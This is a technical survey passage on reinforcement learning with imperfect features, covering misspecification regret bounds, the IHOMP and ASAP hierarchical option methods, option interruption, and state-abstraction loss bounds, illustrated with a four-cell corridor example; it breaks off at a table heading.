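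The two sides disagree about emphasis but do not contradict each other. Du and colleagues acknowledge in a later version of their paper that the replies confirm how its bound depends on the error and the number of features. The replies are more useful to a designer because they give a test: the error has to be small compared with 1/√d. Du and colleagues argue that their hard cases may arise in practice, since almost any choice of features produces one in their tree. But that argument concerns features chosen without regard to the reward, and designers normally choose features they expect to be relevant.

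Du and colleagues left open what happens if the features express the optimal action values exactly. Windows on Theory's *Towards a Theory of Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), based on a lecture by Kakade, describes the answer. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2020 that the agent may still need exponentially many steps. Wang, Wang and Kakade proved a related bound in 2021 that applies even if the best action in every state is clearly better than the next best, provided that the agent can only act and observe. With a generative model, such a clear difference makes the problem tractable.

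These exact-feature results are consistent with the positive result of Lattimore and colleagues, which requires the features to fit the action values of every policy, a much stronger condition than fitting only those of the best policy. An agent that is still learning follows poor policies and needs to estimate their values to improve on them.

### Large errors in a few states

All these bounds use the features' worst error in any state. This may be too pessimistic if the features fail badly in only a few states that the agent rarely visits. *On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2024) studies errors that can be large in particular states but are small on average over the states that any policy visits.

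Earlier work had shown that policy-based methods, which adjust the policy directly, can cope with such errors. These methods judge a policy by running it and adding up the rewards. Value-based methods compute estimates from other estimates, so an error in one state can spread to others. Model-based methods learn the transition probabilities and plan with them. Policy-based methods need more data, however, because they must collect fresh samples for every new policy. To get within x of the best return, the best of them needed a number of samples proportional to 1/x³, compared with 1/x² for the other two kinds, so making x ten times smaller took 1,000 times the data instead of 100 times.

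Li and Yang proved that policy-based methods are not inherently more robust. They modified two optimistic algorithms, one value-based and one model-based. In each episode, such an algorithm fits an estimate to its data, considers all candidates that fit nearly as well, and acts on the one with the highest predicted return. If the prediction is wrong, the agent soon finds out. The usual proofs require the true value function or model to be among the candidates, which is impossible if the features cannot express it. Li and Yang therefore widened the range of candidates enough to include the best available approximation.

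They measured the result by regret, the total shortfall over K episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is at most of the order

poly(dH) · (√K + Kζ)

Here H is the number of steps in an episode, d measures how complex the set of possible estimates is, poly(dH) is some polynomial in dH, and ζ bounds the average error. The modified algorithms keep the 1/x² rate, so they have the robustness of policy-based methods but need less data.

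The condition on ζ requires more than a small average error. It has to hold for every policy, including one chosen to reach the states with large errors. An error in D would therefore not count as rare in the corridor world, because every route to G passes through D. The condition also limits the average of the second, third and fourth powers of the error. Suppose that on one step in 10,000, whatever the agent does, an accident puts it in a state where the estimate is off by 1, and that the estimate is exact everywhere else. The average error and the average fourth power are then both 0.0001, but ζ has to be at least the fourth root of the average fourth power, which is 0.1.

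A designer rarely knows ζ, so Li and Yang gave a procedure for finding a suitable value. It starts with a guess of 1 and halves it in each round, making each round longer than the last. As long as the guess is not much below the true ζ, the returns in successive rounds should be close. When they differ by too much, the procedure stops and uses the policy from before the change. The regret is of the same order as when ζ is known.

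### Losses that remain however long the agent trains

The √K part of the regret, divided by the number of episodes, shrinks towards zero, but the Kζ part leaves a constant loss per episode. For example, even after the corridor agent without features has learned that p = 1/2 is best, it still loses 4 per episode compared with an agent that knows its cell, or 4,000 over 1,000 episodes.

Recent regret bounds contain similar terms. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied problems in which the only unknown is something that the agent cannot influence, such as the demand for a shop's goods. Since the agent observes demand whatever it orders, it never has to try an inferior action just to learn from it. The researchers proved that an agent which always acts on its current best estimate can do well in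 this setting. But if the features don't fit, the regret bound gains a term proportional to

H K ε_B / √λ₀

where λ₀ is larger when the states used for fitting cover the features more evenly. Liang and colleagues note that a loss growing in proportion to Kε_B is unavoidable in general, even for a learner with ideal information. Removing the need to explore thus leaves the cost of poor features in place.

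Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, found a different dependence on the error. In their setting, the agent pays a penalty for departing from a reference policy, as is common when developers train language models on human feedback. Over T episodes, the additional term is of the order

η H³ T ζ²

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Because the error is squared, halving it cuts this term to a quarter, whereas the terms in the other two bounds only fall by half.

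The square comes from the penalty, which makes the best policy spread its choices over several actions in proportion to how good they are. A slightly wrong estimate shifts the probabilities slightly, and a small shift near the optimum makes the policy only very slightly worse. A greedy agent can switch entirely to another action because of an equally small error, as happened with the tie in the corridor.

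Poor features can still do harm under the penalty. Hong and colleagues measure regret against the best policy for the penalised objective, and that policy may earn less of the original reward than the best policy without the penalty. The term also grows as the penalty gets weaker. Their ζ bounds the error for every state and action, which is a stricter requirement than Li and Yang's average, and the algorithm requires its value in advance. It is an open question whether any algorithm could achieve a smaller term in this setting.

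The algorithms in these proofs are also more cautious than many that people use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning methods lack global convergence guarantees once a problem is too large for a table. Training may therefore not find the best policy that the features allow, so an agent with poor features may lose more than the additive terms account for. Even perfect training would leave the corridor agent at a return of 2. To recover the missing 4, the designer has to give it a feature that distinguishes the cells or change the form of its policy, for example by adding options.

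## Learning options to repair missing features

The corridor agent without features can recover the missing 4 with the options "go right until C" and "go up until G", because each option repeats a single action. A designer who knew the layout could write both by hand. IHOMP, an algorithm that Mankowitz and colleagues proposed for such problems, learns them from the rewards once the designer has divided the states into regions. *Bootstrapping Skills* (Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor, 2015) earlier described the same algorithm under a different name and proved its guarantee in full.

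### How IHOMP works

The options, one per region, can be arbitrary at the start. The inter-option policy never changes. It runs the option that belongs to the agent's current region, and that option stops only when the agent leaves the region. The algorithm takes the regions in turn and goes through four steps for each:

1. Estimate the value V(s) of the states when the agent uses all the current options together.
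2. Build a local problem from the region's states. Moves within the region have their usual rewards. A move out of the region ends the local episode with a reward of r + γV(y), where r is the ordinary reward for the move and y is the state the agent enters.
3. Solve the local problem with any reinforcement learning algorithm that produces a parameterised policy.
4. Replace the region's option with the solution.

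One pass updates every region once, and the designer chooses how many passes to make. Because the exit reward includes V(y), an option learns to leave its region at a better exit even if a worse one is closer. The options change one at a time because the value of each depends on the others. If they all changed at once, each would train on outdated exit rewards.

Suppose the corridor's regions are {A, B} and {C, D}, and both options start as "always right". The agent gets stuck in C, and its return is −100. IHOMP updates the option for {A, B} first. Nothing the agent does there can change the return yet, because it still gets stuck if it enters C, so training may produce any option, such as "always up". IHOMP then updates the option for {C, D}. Moving from D to G gives −1 + 10 = 9, so the best option is "always up", and the value of C becomes 8. On the second pass, moving from B to C gives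 −1 + 8 = 7, so the option for {A, B} becomes "always right". The return is now 6, the same as for an agent that knows its cell. If IHOMP had started with {C, D}, one pass would have been enough.

The result depends on where the boundary lies. With the regions {A} and {B, C, D}, the option for A goes right and takes one step. The other option has to go right once and up twice without knowing when to change direction. If it goes right with probability p, this takes

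1/p + 2/(1 − p)

steps on average. The minimum is about 5.83 steps, at p ≈ 0.41, so the whole episode takes 6.83 steps and the return is 3.17.

There are seven ways to divide the four cells into two regions, and only one of them restores the full return:

| Regions | Best return with one option per region |
|---|---|
| All four cells together (the flat policy) | 2 |
| {A, C} and {B, D}, or {A, D} and {B, C} | 2 |
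| Any one cell alone, the other three together | 3.17 |
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 6 |

Two of the divisions give no improvement, because each of their regions contains one cell where the agent should go right and one where it should go up. A useful region groups cells that need the same action. The inter-option policy also needs the agent's current region as input, information the flat policy never had, so the improvement may not be due to hierarchy itself.

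### The guarantee

The theorem for IHOMP assumes that every reward lies between 0 and 1. If L is again the largest loss from any starting state, then

L ≤ mη / (1 − γ)² + ε

Apart from the discount factor γ, the symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of regions.
- η is the misspecification error, the most by which any trained option falls short of the best policy for its local problem, from any state in its region.
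- ε is what remains because the algorithm stops after a limited number of passes. It can be any positive number, provided that the algorithm makes at least log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ passes.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires 44 passes.

The proof in Mankowitz and colleagues' 2015 paper follows the effect of a single update. A new option may be up to η worse than the old one, since training is imperfect. The agent may return to the region many times and lose η on each visit, so the update can lower the value of any state by at most η/(1 − γ). Inside the region, the update also helps. The new option is nearly the best way to reach the other regions, and leaving takes at least one step, so any error in the values of those regions counts for at most γ times as much. If D is the largest distance from the optimal values before a pass, then after all m updates it is at most

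γD + mη/(1 − γ)

Over many passes, the initial distance shrinks to ε, while the errors added by each pass build up to mη/(1 − γ)².

When γ = 0.9, values cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If η = 0.05, every option's value is within 0.05 of the best local policy's, which is half a percent of that range. Yet with m = 4, the bound is 4 × 0.05 / 0.01 = 20, plus ε. No policy can lose more than 10, so the bound is uninformative here. For the first term to be smaller than the largest possible loss, η would have to be below 0.025 at γ = 0.9, and below 0.0025 at γ = 0.99, where values can reach 100.

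Much of this looseness comes from allowing each update to damage the other regions. Suppose instead that the options have settled, so that each one is within η of the best for a local problem built from the final values. An agent that followed the best policy to the edge of its region and the learned options from there on would lose at most γL. The learned option is at most η worse than that, so

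L ≤ η + γL, and therefore L ≤ η/(1 − γ)

In the example this is 0.5, or 5% of the range, however many regions there are. However, the options may never settle if the training algorithm produces a different result each time.

Both bounds depend on η, which the theorem takes as given. Mankowitz and colleagues remark that η would be zero with an exact solver, but this is true only if the options can express the best local policies. In the corridor with regions {A} and {B, C, D}, an exact solver finds p ≈ 0.41, and the option still gets only 4.17 from B, where 7 is possible. Its η is 2.83, which is also the agent's total loss. (The theorem itself doesn't apply to the corridor, which has no discounting, but the agent passes through each region only once, so the losses simply add up.)

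A finer partition usually lowers η, because each option has less to do, but it also raises m. If the value estimates are off by up to ν, the bound has η + ν in place of η.

### Tests with fixed partitions

Mankowitz and colleagues chose tasks on which a flat policy of the same form as the options did badly. Puddle World is a continuous square where the agent must reach a goal while avoiding two puddles. Each option used the same action probabilities in every state, as in the corridor. A flat policy of this kind can only head in one general direction and earned a low average reward. With a 2 × 2 grid of regions, IHOMP came close to the best achievable reward after two passes, even though it did not begin in the region with the goal.

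Every grid the researchers tried did better than the flat policy, but a 3 × 3 grid did better than a 4 × 4 one. The theorem's factor m allows for this, but they found that η mattered more than m in practice and concluded that the 3 × 3 design suited the task better. This may be because a finer grid does not always keep the boundaries of a coarser one. If the lines are evenly spaced, a 4 × 4 grid contains the lines of a 2 × 2 grid but not those of a 3 × 3 grid.

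They also found that many of the 16 options learned on the 4 × 4 grid pointed in the same direction, and five would have been enough. IHOMP trains an option for every region, which requires much more training when the state has many dimensions, because each dimension multiplies the number of grid cells. The researchers suggested concentrating on the regions that an expert visits.

The results were similar in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In a dungeon built in Minecraft, the agent had to get around a barrier to reach gold blocks. Two options were enough, one to reach the end of the barrier and one to go from there to the gold. The agent learned them in a simulator and then used them in the game.

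Pinball was a harder test because the agent must steer a ball past irregular obstacles and account for its speed. The options used five features, which were a constant, the ball's two coordinates and its two velocities. A flat policy with the same features could not solve the task. IHOMP divided the table into a 4 × 3 grid and learned 12 options that solved the task, although the average reward stayed below the optimum. Mankowitz and colleagues attributed the remaining loss to the obstacles, the ball's abrupt changes of direction in collisions, and the partition. On a simpler maze in the same domain, four options with these features were close to optimal.

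In these experiments, the policies had poor features, but the value estimates used much richer ones. In Pinball, for example, the algorithm stored the values of 1,000 sampled states and gave any other state the value of its nearest neighbour. IHOMP needs such estimates because a sensible exit reward depends on the value of the state beyond the boundary. The method therefore suits a designer who has good information during training and wants a simple policy afterwards. The experiments provide no evidence that it would work if the states cannot be told apart even in training.

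### Moving the boundaries by interrupting options

Designing a good partition may be about as hard as designing good features. In the Two Rooms task, Mankowitz and colleagues deliberately gave IHOMP a bad partition. The agent had to get past a wall to reach a goal in the other room, and each of its two options could move it in only one general direction. With the given boundary between regions, the agent left the first region too early and got trapped behind the wall.

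To repair the partition, they let the agent switch options before it reached a boundary. The idea goes back to Sutton and colleagues, who proposed interrupting an option whenever another has a higher value. If the options themselves stay fixed, the result is never worse than running each option to its end, as Klissarov and colleagues note. The version added to IHOMP, regularised option interruption, stops option j in state s if

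Q(s, j) < V(s) − ρ

Here Q(s, j) is the expected return from running option j in state s, and V(s) is the highest such value over all options. The penalty ρ ≥ 0 prevents switches that would bring only a small gain. The comparison of values, rather than the region boundaries, now determines when an option stops, and so defines a new partition.

This can repair the bad partition of the corridor. After training on {A} and {B, C, D}, one option always goes right and the other, mixed option goes right with probability 0.41. The mixed option is worth 4.17 in B and 6.59 in C. Going right in B and switching to the mixed option in C is worth −1 + 6.59 = 5.59, so "always right" continues through B and stops in C, where another step right would only lower the return by 1. The return rises from 3.17 to 4.59. The mixed option is now used only in C and D, so retraining turns it into "always up", and the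 return reaches 6. This repair requires value estimates that distinguish B from C.

The penalty comes from earlier work on planning with options designed by someone else. Mankowitz, Mann and Mannor (2014), in *Time-Regularized Interrupting Options*, kept each option's policy fixed and changed only its stopping rule. They proved that repeated interruption without a penalty converges to the best result that new stopping rules can achieve. But it tends to cut options into very short pieces, which loses much of the planning speed that options provide. A penalty keeps options longer but weakens the guarantee, because the procedure may end in a local optimum.

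One test used a simulated city with four bus lines, each running in one direction without stopping. Passengers could not change lines, so they could not reach a new shopping centre. Interruption added stops where changing lines was worthwhile, and a penalty of 0.05 produced fewer stops while still giving an optimal route. In one layout, a single round of interruption was not enough, because a good place to stop one option depended on where the others stopped.

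In another test, an agent managed a warehouse with two options, "fill the warehouse" and "order nothing". Initially, neither option ever stopped. An order cost 20 plus 0.2 per item, while running out cost 100 plus 10 for each missing item. The agent had to wait long enough to place large orders but not so long that it ran out. Without a penalty, the planner found the optimal times to reorder. Stronger penalties made the options last longer but reduced the reward.

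A penalty can also make the procedure unstable. Suppose that in the corridor ρ is 1.5 and "always right" currently stops in C. Staying for one more step would reduce the return by only 1, less than the penalty, so the rule makes the option continue. The option then stays in C forever, its value drops sharply, and the next round makes it stop there again. Mankowitz and colleagues prevented such cycles by dropping the penalty wherever the previous version of the option already stopped.

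Keeping options long matters even more while the agent is still learning what each option should do. Klissarov and colleagues warn that unrestricted interruption may then reduce every option to a single step, leaving a flat policy.

In a second theorem, Mankowitz and colleagues state that the loss of IHOMP with interruption is at most the loss without it, for any admissible penalty and initial partition. In Two Rooms, the agent learned new boundaries and reached the goal, although its value estimates were still imperfect and it assigned the wrong option to a small area in one corner. It also reused an option where the designer had not assigned it. The first region's option mostly moved right, and the agent ran it again on the far side of the wall, where the goal lay to the right.

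### Learning the partition as well

Interruption changes the partition indirectly, by comparing values. ASAP, which Mankowitz and colleagues presented later in 2016, uses separate parameters for the partition's boundaries and trains those parameters together with the options, which the paper calls skills.

A boundary in ASAP is a hyperplane, the equivalent of a straight line in any number of dimensions. The designer chooses the number of hyperplanes, K, and a list of features ψ(s) for drawing them. Hyperplane k has a weight vector wₖ. The agent is on its positive side with probability

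pₖ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α wₖ·ψ(s)))

where α sets how sharp the boundary is. On the boundary itself the probability is 1/2, and it approaches 0 or 1 further away. With K hyperplanes there are 2ᴷ combinations of sides, and each combination has its own skill. The probability P(i | s) of using skill i is the product of the probabilities of being on the K sides that define it. With two hyperplanes, for example, the skill for both positive sides has probability p₁(s)p₂(s).

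If σᵢ(a | s) is the probability that skill i takes action a, the complete policy is

π(a | s) = Σᵢ P(i | s) σᵢ(a | s)

The agent samples a skill at every step, so a skill lasts only as long as the agent keeps choosing it. Near the boundary between two skills' regions, the policy mixes the two skills.

Because this formula is smooth, ASAP can train all its parameters with a policy gradient method, which changes them in the direction that raises the expected return. The algorithm records the state, skill, action and reward at each step. After an episode with a high return, it makes the recorded skills more likely in the states where the agent used them, and the recorded actions more likely within those skills. A low positive return increases these probabilities less, and a negative return decreases them.

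One hyperplane is enough in the corridor. If the cells are numbered 1 to 4, the boundary goes at 2.5, with "always right" on the lower side and "always up" on the upper side. With α = 1 and a weight of 1 on the cell number, the agent picks the wrong skill 38% of the time in B and C and 18% of the time in A and D. An episode takes 5.66 steps on average, for a return of 4.34. Making the weights ten times as large reduces the errors in B and C to less than 1% and raises the return to 5.99. Training can therefore sharpen a boundary as well as move it. A flat policy with the cell number as a feature could do equally well here, so the example does not show that skills are necessary.

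Under ASAP's theorem, the gradient of the expected return converges to zero if the step sizes shrink suitably, the rewards are bounded and the policy is smooth enough. Small changes to the parameters then no longer help, but the policy may be far from the best that the skills and boundaries can express. Unlike IHOMP's bound, which requires a small η, this theorem does not limit how far the policy can be from the optimum.

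### What ASAP learned

Mankowitz and colleagues tested ASAP on a version of Two Rooms, using one hyperplane based on the agent's coordinates and two skills that ignored the state. ASAP started from a bad partition and learned a nearly optimal combination of partition and skills in about 35,000 episodes. Training only the skills, with the partition fixed at its bad starting position, gave much poorer results.

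Starting from the learned parameters, ASAP then needed only about 5,000 episodes to solve a mirror image of the task. The boundary hardly moved, but the agent relearned both skills. In another test, reversing the sign of the hyperplane's weights swapped the two skills' regions, which solved the mirrored task without further training because the task is symmetric.

Adding more hyperplanes in Two Rooms left the final reward about the same, and ASAP relied mainly on two skills each time. In a task with three rooms, the boundary used a single Fourier feature, a wave-shaped function of the state. A wave can cross the same level several times, so one hyperplane can assign a skill to two separate areas. ASAP learned to reuse a skill in two parts of the map this way.

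The most complex test was simulated soccer, with a striker facing a goalkeeper. The striker could move to the ball, dribble towards the goal or shoot, so each action was already a small skill. ASAP performed nearly as well as a controller designed to score goals. With boundaries based on second-degree polynomials of the positions, different runs found two different partitions, both nearly optimal. Straight boundaries did better. If the polynomials included the plain coordinates, as they usually do, they could have expressed the straight boundaries too, so their worse performance would be a learning error, because training missed a better partition that the features could express.

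When the researchers added a defender, the region boundaries could respond to where the defender stood only if the boundary features included its position. With the defender's sideways position included, the boundaries shifted and the striker learned to dribble around the defender. In ASAP, the designer no longer draws the partition but still has to choose features from which the algorithm can build a good one.

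Conference reviewers raised this point about the work of Mankowitz and colleagues, and also criticised the need to fix K in advance. ASAP can leave some skills almost unused, as it did in Two Rooms, but it cannot add a hyperplane if K is too small. Choosing a large K to be safe takes more memory and computation, because the algorithm has to store and train every skill, including those it ends up ignoring. Ten hyperplanes give 1,024 skills. One reviewer noted that the tasks were simple, and another asked for a comparison with an ordinary policy that had suitable features.

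### Later work on regions

A more recent method can choose the number of regions as it runs, although it starts from a policy that already works. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) wanted to replace a trained neural network with simple formulas that people can read. Their algorithm keeps a list of reference points, assigns each state to the nearest one, and fits a linear policy to the network's actions in each region. It adds a reference point where the linear policy imitates the network too poorly, and merges neighbouring regions that have nearly identical policies.

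Deproost and colleagues applied this 85 times to a network trained on a navigation task and 40 times to one trained on a continuous version of Mountain Car. The resulting policies performed about as well as the networks, and sometimes slightly better. The designer still has to set the thresholds for splitting and merging, but doesn't have to know in advance where the boundaries should be. The method requires a good policy to imitate, so it could help a designer who can train a complex policy but needs a simpler one. IHOMP and ASAP address the case where there is no good policy to imitate.

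*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) focuses on the guarantee instead. The designer supplies the partition and a small model of how the agent can move between regions. For each move, the algorithm looks for an option that is likely enough to reach the intended region quickly enough. These requirements are explicit constraints on training, whereas IHOMP favors some exits over others only through their values. If suitable options exist, a good plan in the small model yields a nearly optimal policy in the full problem, and the algorithm finds one using polynomially many samples. It also tolerates some inaccuracy in the small model.

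The options in this method depend on both the agent's current region and the one it came from, because where it enters a region affects what it should do there. In the corridor, an agent that enters {B, C, D} at B needs an option that mixes right and up, but if it could enter at C, it should always go up. IHOMP would have to use the same option for both. Knowing the previous region can separate such cases, but only if the agent reaches the two entrances from different regions. That depends on the partition, and Cipollone and colleagues leave learning partitions outside the scope of their work.

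## What the repair depends on, and when abstraction adds errors

If each option runs only in its own region, a flat policy that also takes the region as input can act exactly as the hierarchy does. In the corridor with regions {A, B} and {C, D}, that flat policy is "go right in {A, B} and up in {C, D}". Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, proves the general result for options that can start anywhere in one region and stop as soon as the agent leaves it. The upper-level rule picks one option per region, and each state belongs to exactly one region, so the current state determines which option is running and therefore how the agent acts.

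The IHOMP experiments are therefore open to the objection that the improvement may have come from extra state information and extra parameters that the flat baseline lacked. In Pinball, the flat policy used the same five features as each of the 12 options. If a policy scores each action by a weighted sum of features, the flat policy had 5 weights per action and the options together had 60. The ball's region was not strictly new information, because it depends only on coordinates the flat policy already had, but a weighted sum of those coordinates cannot express "do something different inside this rectangle".

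A fairer baseline would have 60 features, with one copy of the original five for each region. All copies would be zero except the one for the current region. A policy using these features can express exactly the same behaviour as the 12 options. The objection also applies to ASAP. It picks a skill at every step, so its complete policy is already a flat policy of a particular form.

### Replies to the objection

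The equivalence covers what the finished policy can express, but not how easily an agent can find it. In IHOMP, what the agent does in other regions affects an option only through that option's exit rewards. A flat policy with 60 features would normally learn from whole episodes, whose returns also depend on what the agent does in the other 11 regions. A designer could instead train the flat policy one region at a time, but that would be the same procedure as IHOMP.

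Another reply is that the agent can learn the regions, as it does in ASAP. But ASAP builds the regions' boundaries from features that a flat policy could also use.

Reuse is harder for a flat policy to match. In Two Rooms, interruption let the agent reuse one region's option in another part of the map. A flat policy with separate weights for each region would have to learn the same behaviour twice. It is less clear how much reuse helps across tasks, since ASAP had to relearn both skills for the mirror image of Two Rooms.

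The equivalence also fails if more than one option can be running in the same state. Abel describes a state that the agent may enter while running either of two options, or in which an option may just have stopped. What happens next can depend on which of these is the case, not only on the state. An agent that cannot tell the corridor's cells apart could reach G with the options "right twice" and "up twice", but only by counting its steps and remembering which option it had already run. A flat policy given the same memory as an input could do equally well. Options can therefore close a feature gap only if the regions, the stopping rules or a memory supply the missing information.

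### Exploration

Hierarchy can also help an agent whose features are already good enough. Klissarov and colleagues group the benefits of hierarchy into exploration, credit assignment (working out which decisions led to a reward) and transfer to new tasks. Better exploration and credit assignment reduce the learning gap but not the feature gap.

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to separate these benefits on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot. The robot had to walk through a U-shaped corridor, push an obstacle out of its way, or push a small block to a target, either in the open or in a maze. In the main hierarchical method, the upper level chose a nearby position every ten steps, and the lower level received a subgoal reward for approaching it. Badly chosen subgoal rewards can cause errors, but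 positions suited these tasks. The hierarchical agents did well within 10 million steps, while flat agents made almost no progress. The agents could observe the full state, so missing information did not cause the flat agents' poor results.

The ten-step interval set both how long the robot pursued each position and the time span over which the upper level learned. The researchers varied the two separately. For learning, any interval longer than one step worked about as well as ten. For collecting experience, longer intervals helped somewhat on three of the tasks, but even agents using one-step intervals often made progress where flat agents had failed.

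A flat "shadow" agent then learned from experience that came 30% from the hierarchical agent and 70% from its own attempts. As long as it learned from the sum of several steps' rewards at a time, it nearly matched the hierarchical agent, doing slightly worse in the U-shaped corridor. A flat policy could thus learn the tasks once it had seen good experience.

Two flat methods that imitated the hierarchy's exploration supported this explanation. One switched at random between an agent that pursued the task and another that practised reaching random positions. The other switched among five agents that all pursued the task. Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks.

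Nachum and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit came from exploration. They note that Jong and colleagues had also identified exploration as a key benefit of options in 2008, and had traced most of the remaining benefit to experience replay (learning repeatedly from stored experience). But one of the 2019 results supports the argument for local training, because separate networks for separate policies consistently did better than one shared network with several outputs. The 2019 experiments covered only hierarchies with a fixed interval and did not test transfer.

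More recent results suggest that exploration plays a smaller role. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) describes agents that explore by adding noise to the internal activations of a trained sequence model instead of varying individual actions. The baseline methods also succeeded fairly often early in training but could not build on those successes. This suggests that longer time steps help an agent use good experience as well as find it.

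### Longer time steps can make values easier to learn

Training on a fixed dataset rules out exploration as an explanation, because the agent collects no experience of its own. Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used this setting to study HIQL, a two-level method in which the upper level proposes a subgoal some way ahead and the lower level tries to reach it. On many of eight difficult maze tasks, HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time. When they replaced the upper level with a rule that always chose the next part of the shortest path, success rose to around 90%. The lower level was therefore good enough, and the problem was the choice of subgoals.

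The upper level learns to prefer subgoals with a higher value than the current state. Each step costs 1 until the agent reaches the goal, so a state d steps away has a value of

V = −(1 − γᵈ) / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the values of states 1,000 and 975 steps from the goal differ by about 0.001, on a scale that runs to 100. A very small error can reverse their order, and the upper level then learns to move away from the goal.

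Ahn and colleagues kept the two levels but updated the upper level's values over blocks of n steps, with a reward of −1 and one discount per block. If n = 25, the same two states are 40 and 39 blocks from the goal, and their values differ by 0.68. The experiments used n = 15 for a four-legged robot and n = 20 for a humanoid. In the table, the number in brackets is the share of comparisons along good routes in which the state closer to the goal had the higher value.

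| Task | HIQL | HIQL with a higher discount factor | Updates over n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 4% (0.75) | 3% (0.76) | 75% (0.97) |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 2% (0.91) | 0% (0.79) | 37% (0.94) |
| Humanoid, large maze | 12% (0.76) | 22% (0.75) | 57% (0.89) |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 28% (0.71) | 2% (0.72) | 79% (0.94) |

The method in the middle column replaces γ with γ^(1/n), which also spreads out the values of distant states but still updates them one step at a time. It helped on only one of the four tasks. Ahn and colleagues argue that one-step updates are more sensitive to noise over long distances. With blocks of 25 steps, information about a goal 1,000 steps away passes through 40 updates instead of 1,000, so errors have fewer chances to build up. Extra state information cannot explain the improvement, because both methods used the same hierarchy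 and data.

As the block length n rose from 1 to 20, the order of the values generally became more reliable, but beyond a certain point it became less reliable again. Ahn and colleagues suggest that too much abstraction loses information.

*Spectral Alignment in Forward–Backward Representations via Temporal Abstraction* (Azad, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of why longer steps help. It studies the successor representation, a table of how often the agent can expect to visit each state and action, with later visits discounted. Combining this table with any reward gives the corresponding values. The table is too large to store for a continuous task, so a forward-backward representation approximates each entry by multiplying two lists of d numbers term by term and adding the products. The approximation can therefore combine at most d basic patterns.

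Suppose one pattern in the agent's movements fades to 90% of its strength with each step. With a discount factor of 0.95, its weight in the table is 1/(1 − 0.95 × 0.9), or about 6.9, while a pattern that never fades has a weight of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If the agent instead repeats each action ten times and discounts once per decision, the fading pattern keeps only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of its strength between decisions, and its weight falls to about 1.5. A small d can then give a good approximation, because short-lived details shrink while lasting patterns, such as which room the agent is in, remain.

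In a continuous maze with four rooms, raising d from 25 to 400 without repeating actions did not improve performance. Repeating each action three times helped considerably, five to ten repetitions worked best, and performance began to fall at 50. Moving a cube with a robot arm required finer control, so only a little repetition helped. Azad and colleagues plotted the states that agents visited in the mazes and found that repetition hardly changed the coverage, so better exploration is unlikely to explain the gains there.

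Making values easier to learn does not give a policy the features it lacks. Suppose the corridor agent without features repeats every action twice. It needs one correct decision to get from A to C and another to get from C to G. If it chooses by coin toss, each stage takes two decisions on average, which makes eight steps in total and a return of 2, the same as before. With three repetitions, even an agent that knows its cell wastes its third move right from A, and its best return falls from 6 to 5.

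### Merging states can create a feature error

Designers also simplify problems by merging states, so that the agent treats several states as one. Suppose the corridor agent can recognise every cell, and the designer then merges B and C. The agent should go right in B and up in C, but it now has to use the same probability p of going right in both. The two cells together take

1/p + 1/(1 − p)

steps on average, which is at least 4. With one step each for A and D, an episode takes at least 6 steps, so the best return falls from 6 to 4. The merger has created a feature gap of 2. Merging A with B, or C with D, would have cost nothing.

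A planner can lose much more than this gap. To plan with a merged state, it needs a model of that state, usually an average over the original states. If B and C have equal weight, "right" never leaves the merged state in this model, while "up" leads to D half the time. The planner chooses "up" and predicts a return of 6, based on one step in A, an average of two in the merged state and one in D. In the real corridor, the agent arrives in B, where "up" has no effect, and gets −100.

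Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved bounds on the loss from planning with merged states. One criterion allows states to be in the same group only if, for every action, their optimal action values differ by at most ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss L from any starting state satisfies

L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

Averaging within a group can shift an action value by ε. The planner computes each estimate from other estimates, so these errors accumulate and the total error can reach ε/(1 − γ). Acting greedily on the estimates can reduce the expected return by up to 2/(1 − γ) times that total error, as in the Singh and Yee bound for action values.

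The corridor has no discounting, so the bound doesn't apply to it, but the criterion still picks out sensible groups. With ε = 1, it allows only two mergers, A with B and C with D. Giving each of the resulting regions one option restores the full return. With ε = 2, it also allows the harmful merger of B and C.

At γ = 0.95, the bound is 800ε and values cannot exceed 20, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.025. Another criterion compares the states' rewards and transition probabilities, which a designer may know without solving the problem. Its bound is much weaker, about 1.5 million times ε for a problem with 100 states. The remaining two criteria compare the relative sizes of action values, so they can group states whose values differ in scale.

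Abel and colleagues solved five small problems and then merged states with similar optimal action values. Because this required solving each problem first, it showed how much merging was possible but would not save work in practice. In a grid of 10 rows and 4 columns where moving up was always best, they could merge the 40 cells into 10 states without any loss. In a taxi task with 626 states, performance held until ε reached about 0.025 and then dropped sharply. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, it declined smoothly. Abel and colleagues attribute the difference to the taxi's goal. Once merging removes a distinction the taxi needs, the taxi never completes its task and earns nothing, as happens to the planner in the corridor. The random problem, by contrast, has many policies that are nearly as good as the best one.

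### Combining options with merged states

Merging B and C does no harm if the agent can still distinguish them while an option is running. In the combinations that Abel studies, the upper level chooses options based only on the region, but an option's policy can depend on the exact state. An option for {B, C} that goes right in B and up in C restores the return of 6.

For each region, Abel compares the available options with the optimal option, which follows the best overall policy until it leaves the region. Each condition below is enough to limit the loss if at least one option in every region meets it. Rewards are at most 1, and n is the number of states.

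| How close the option must be to the optimal one | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
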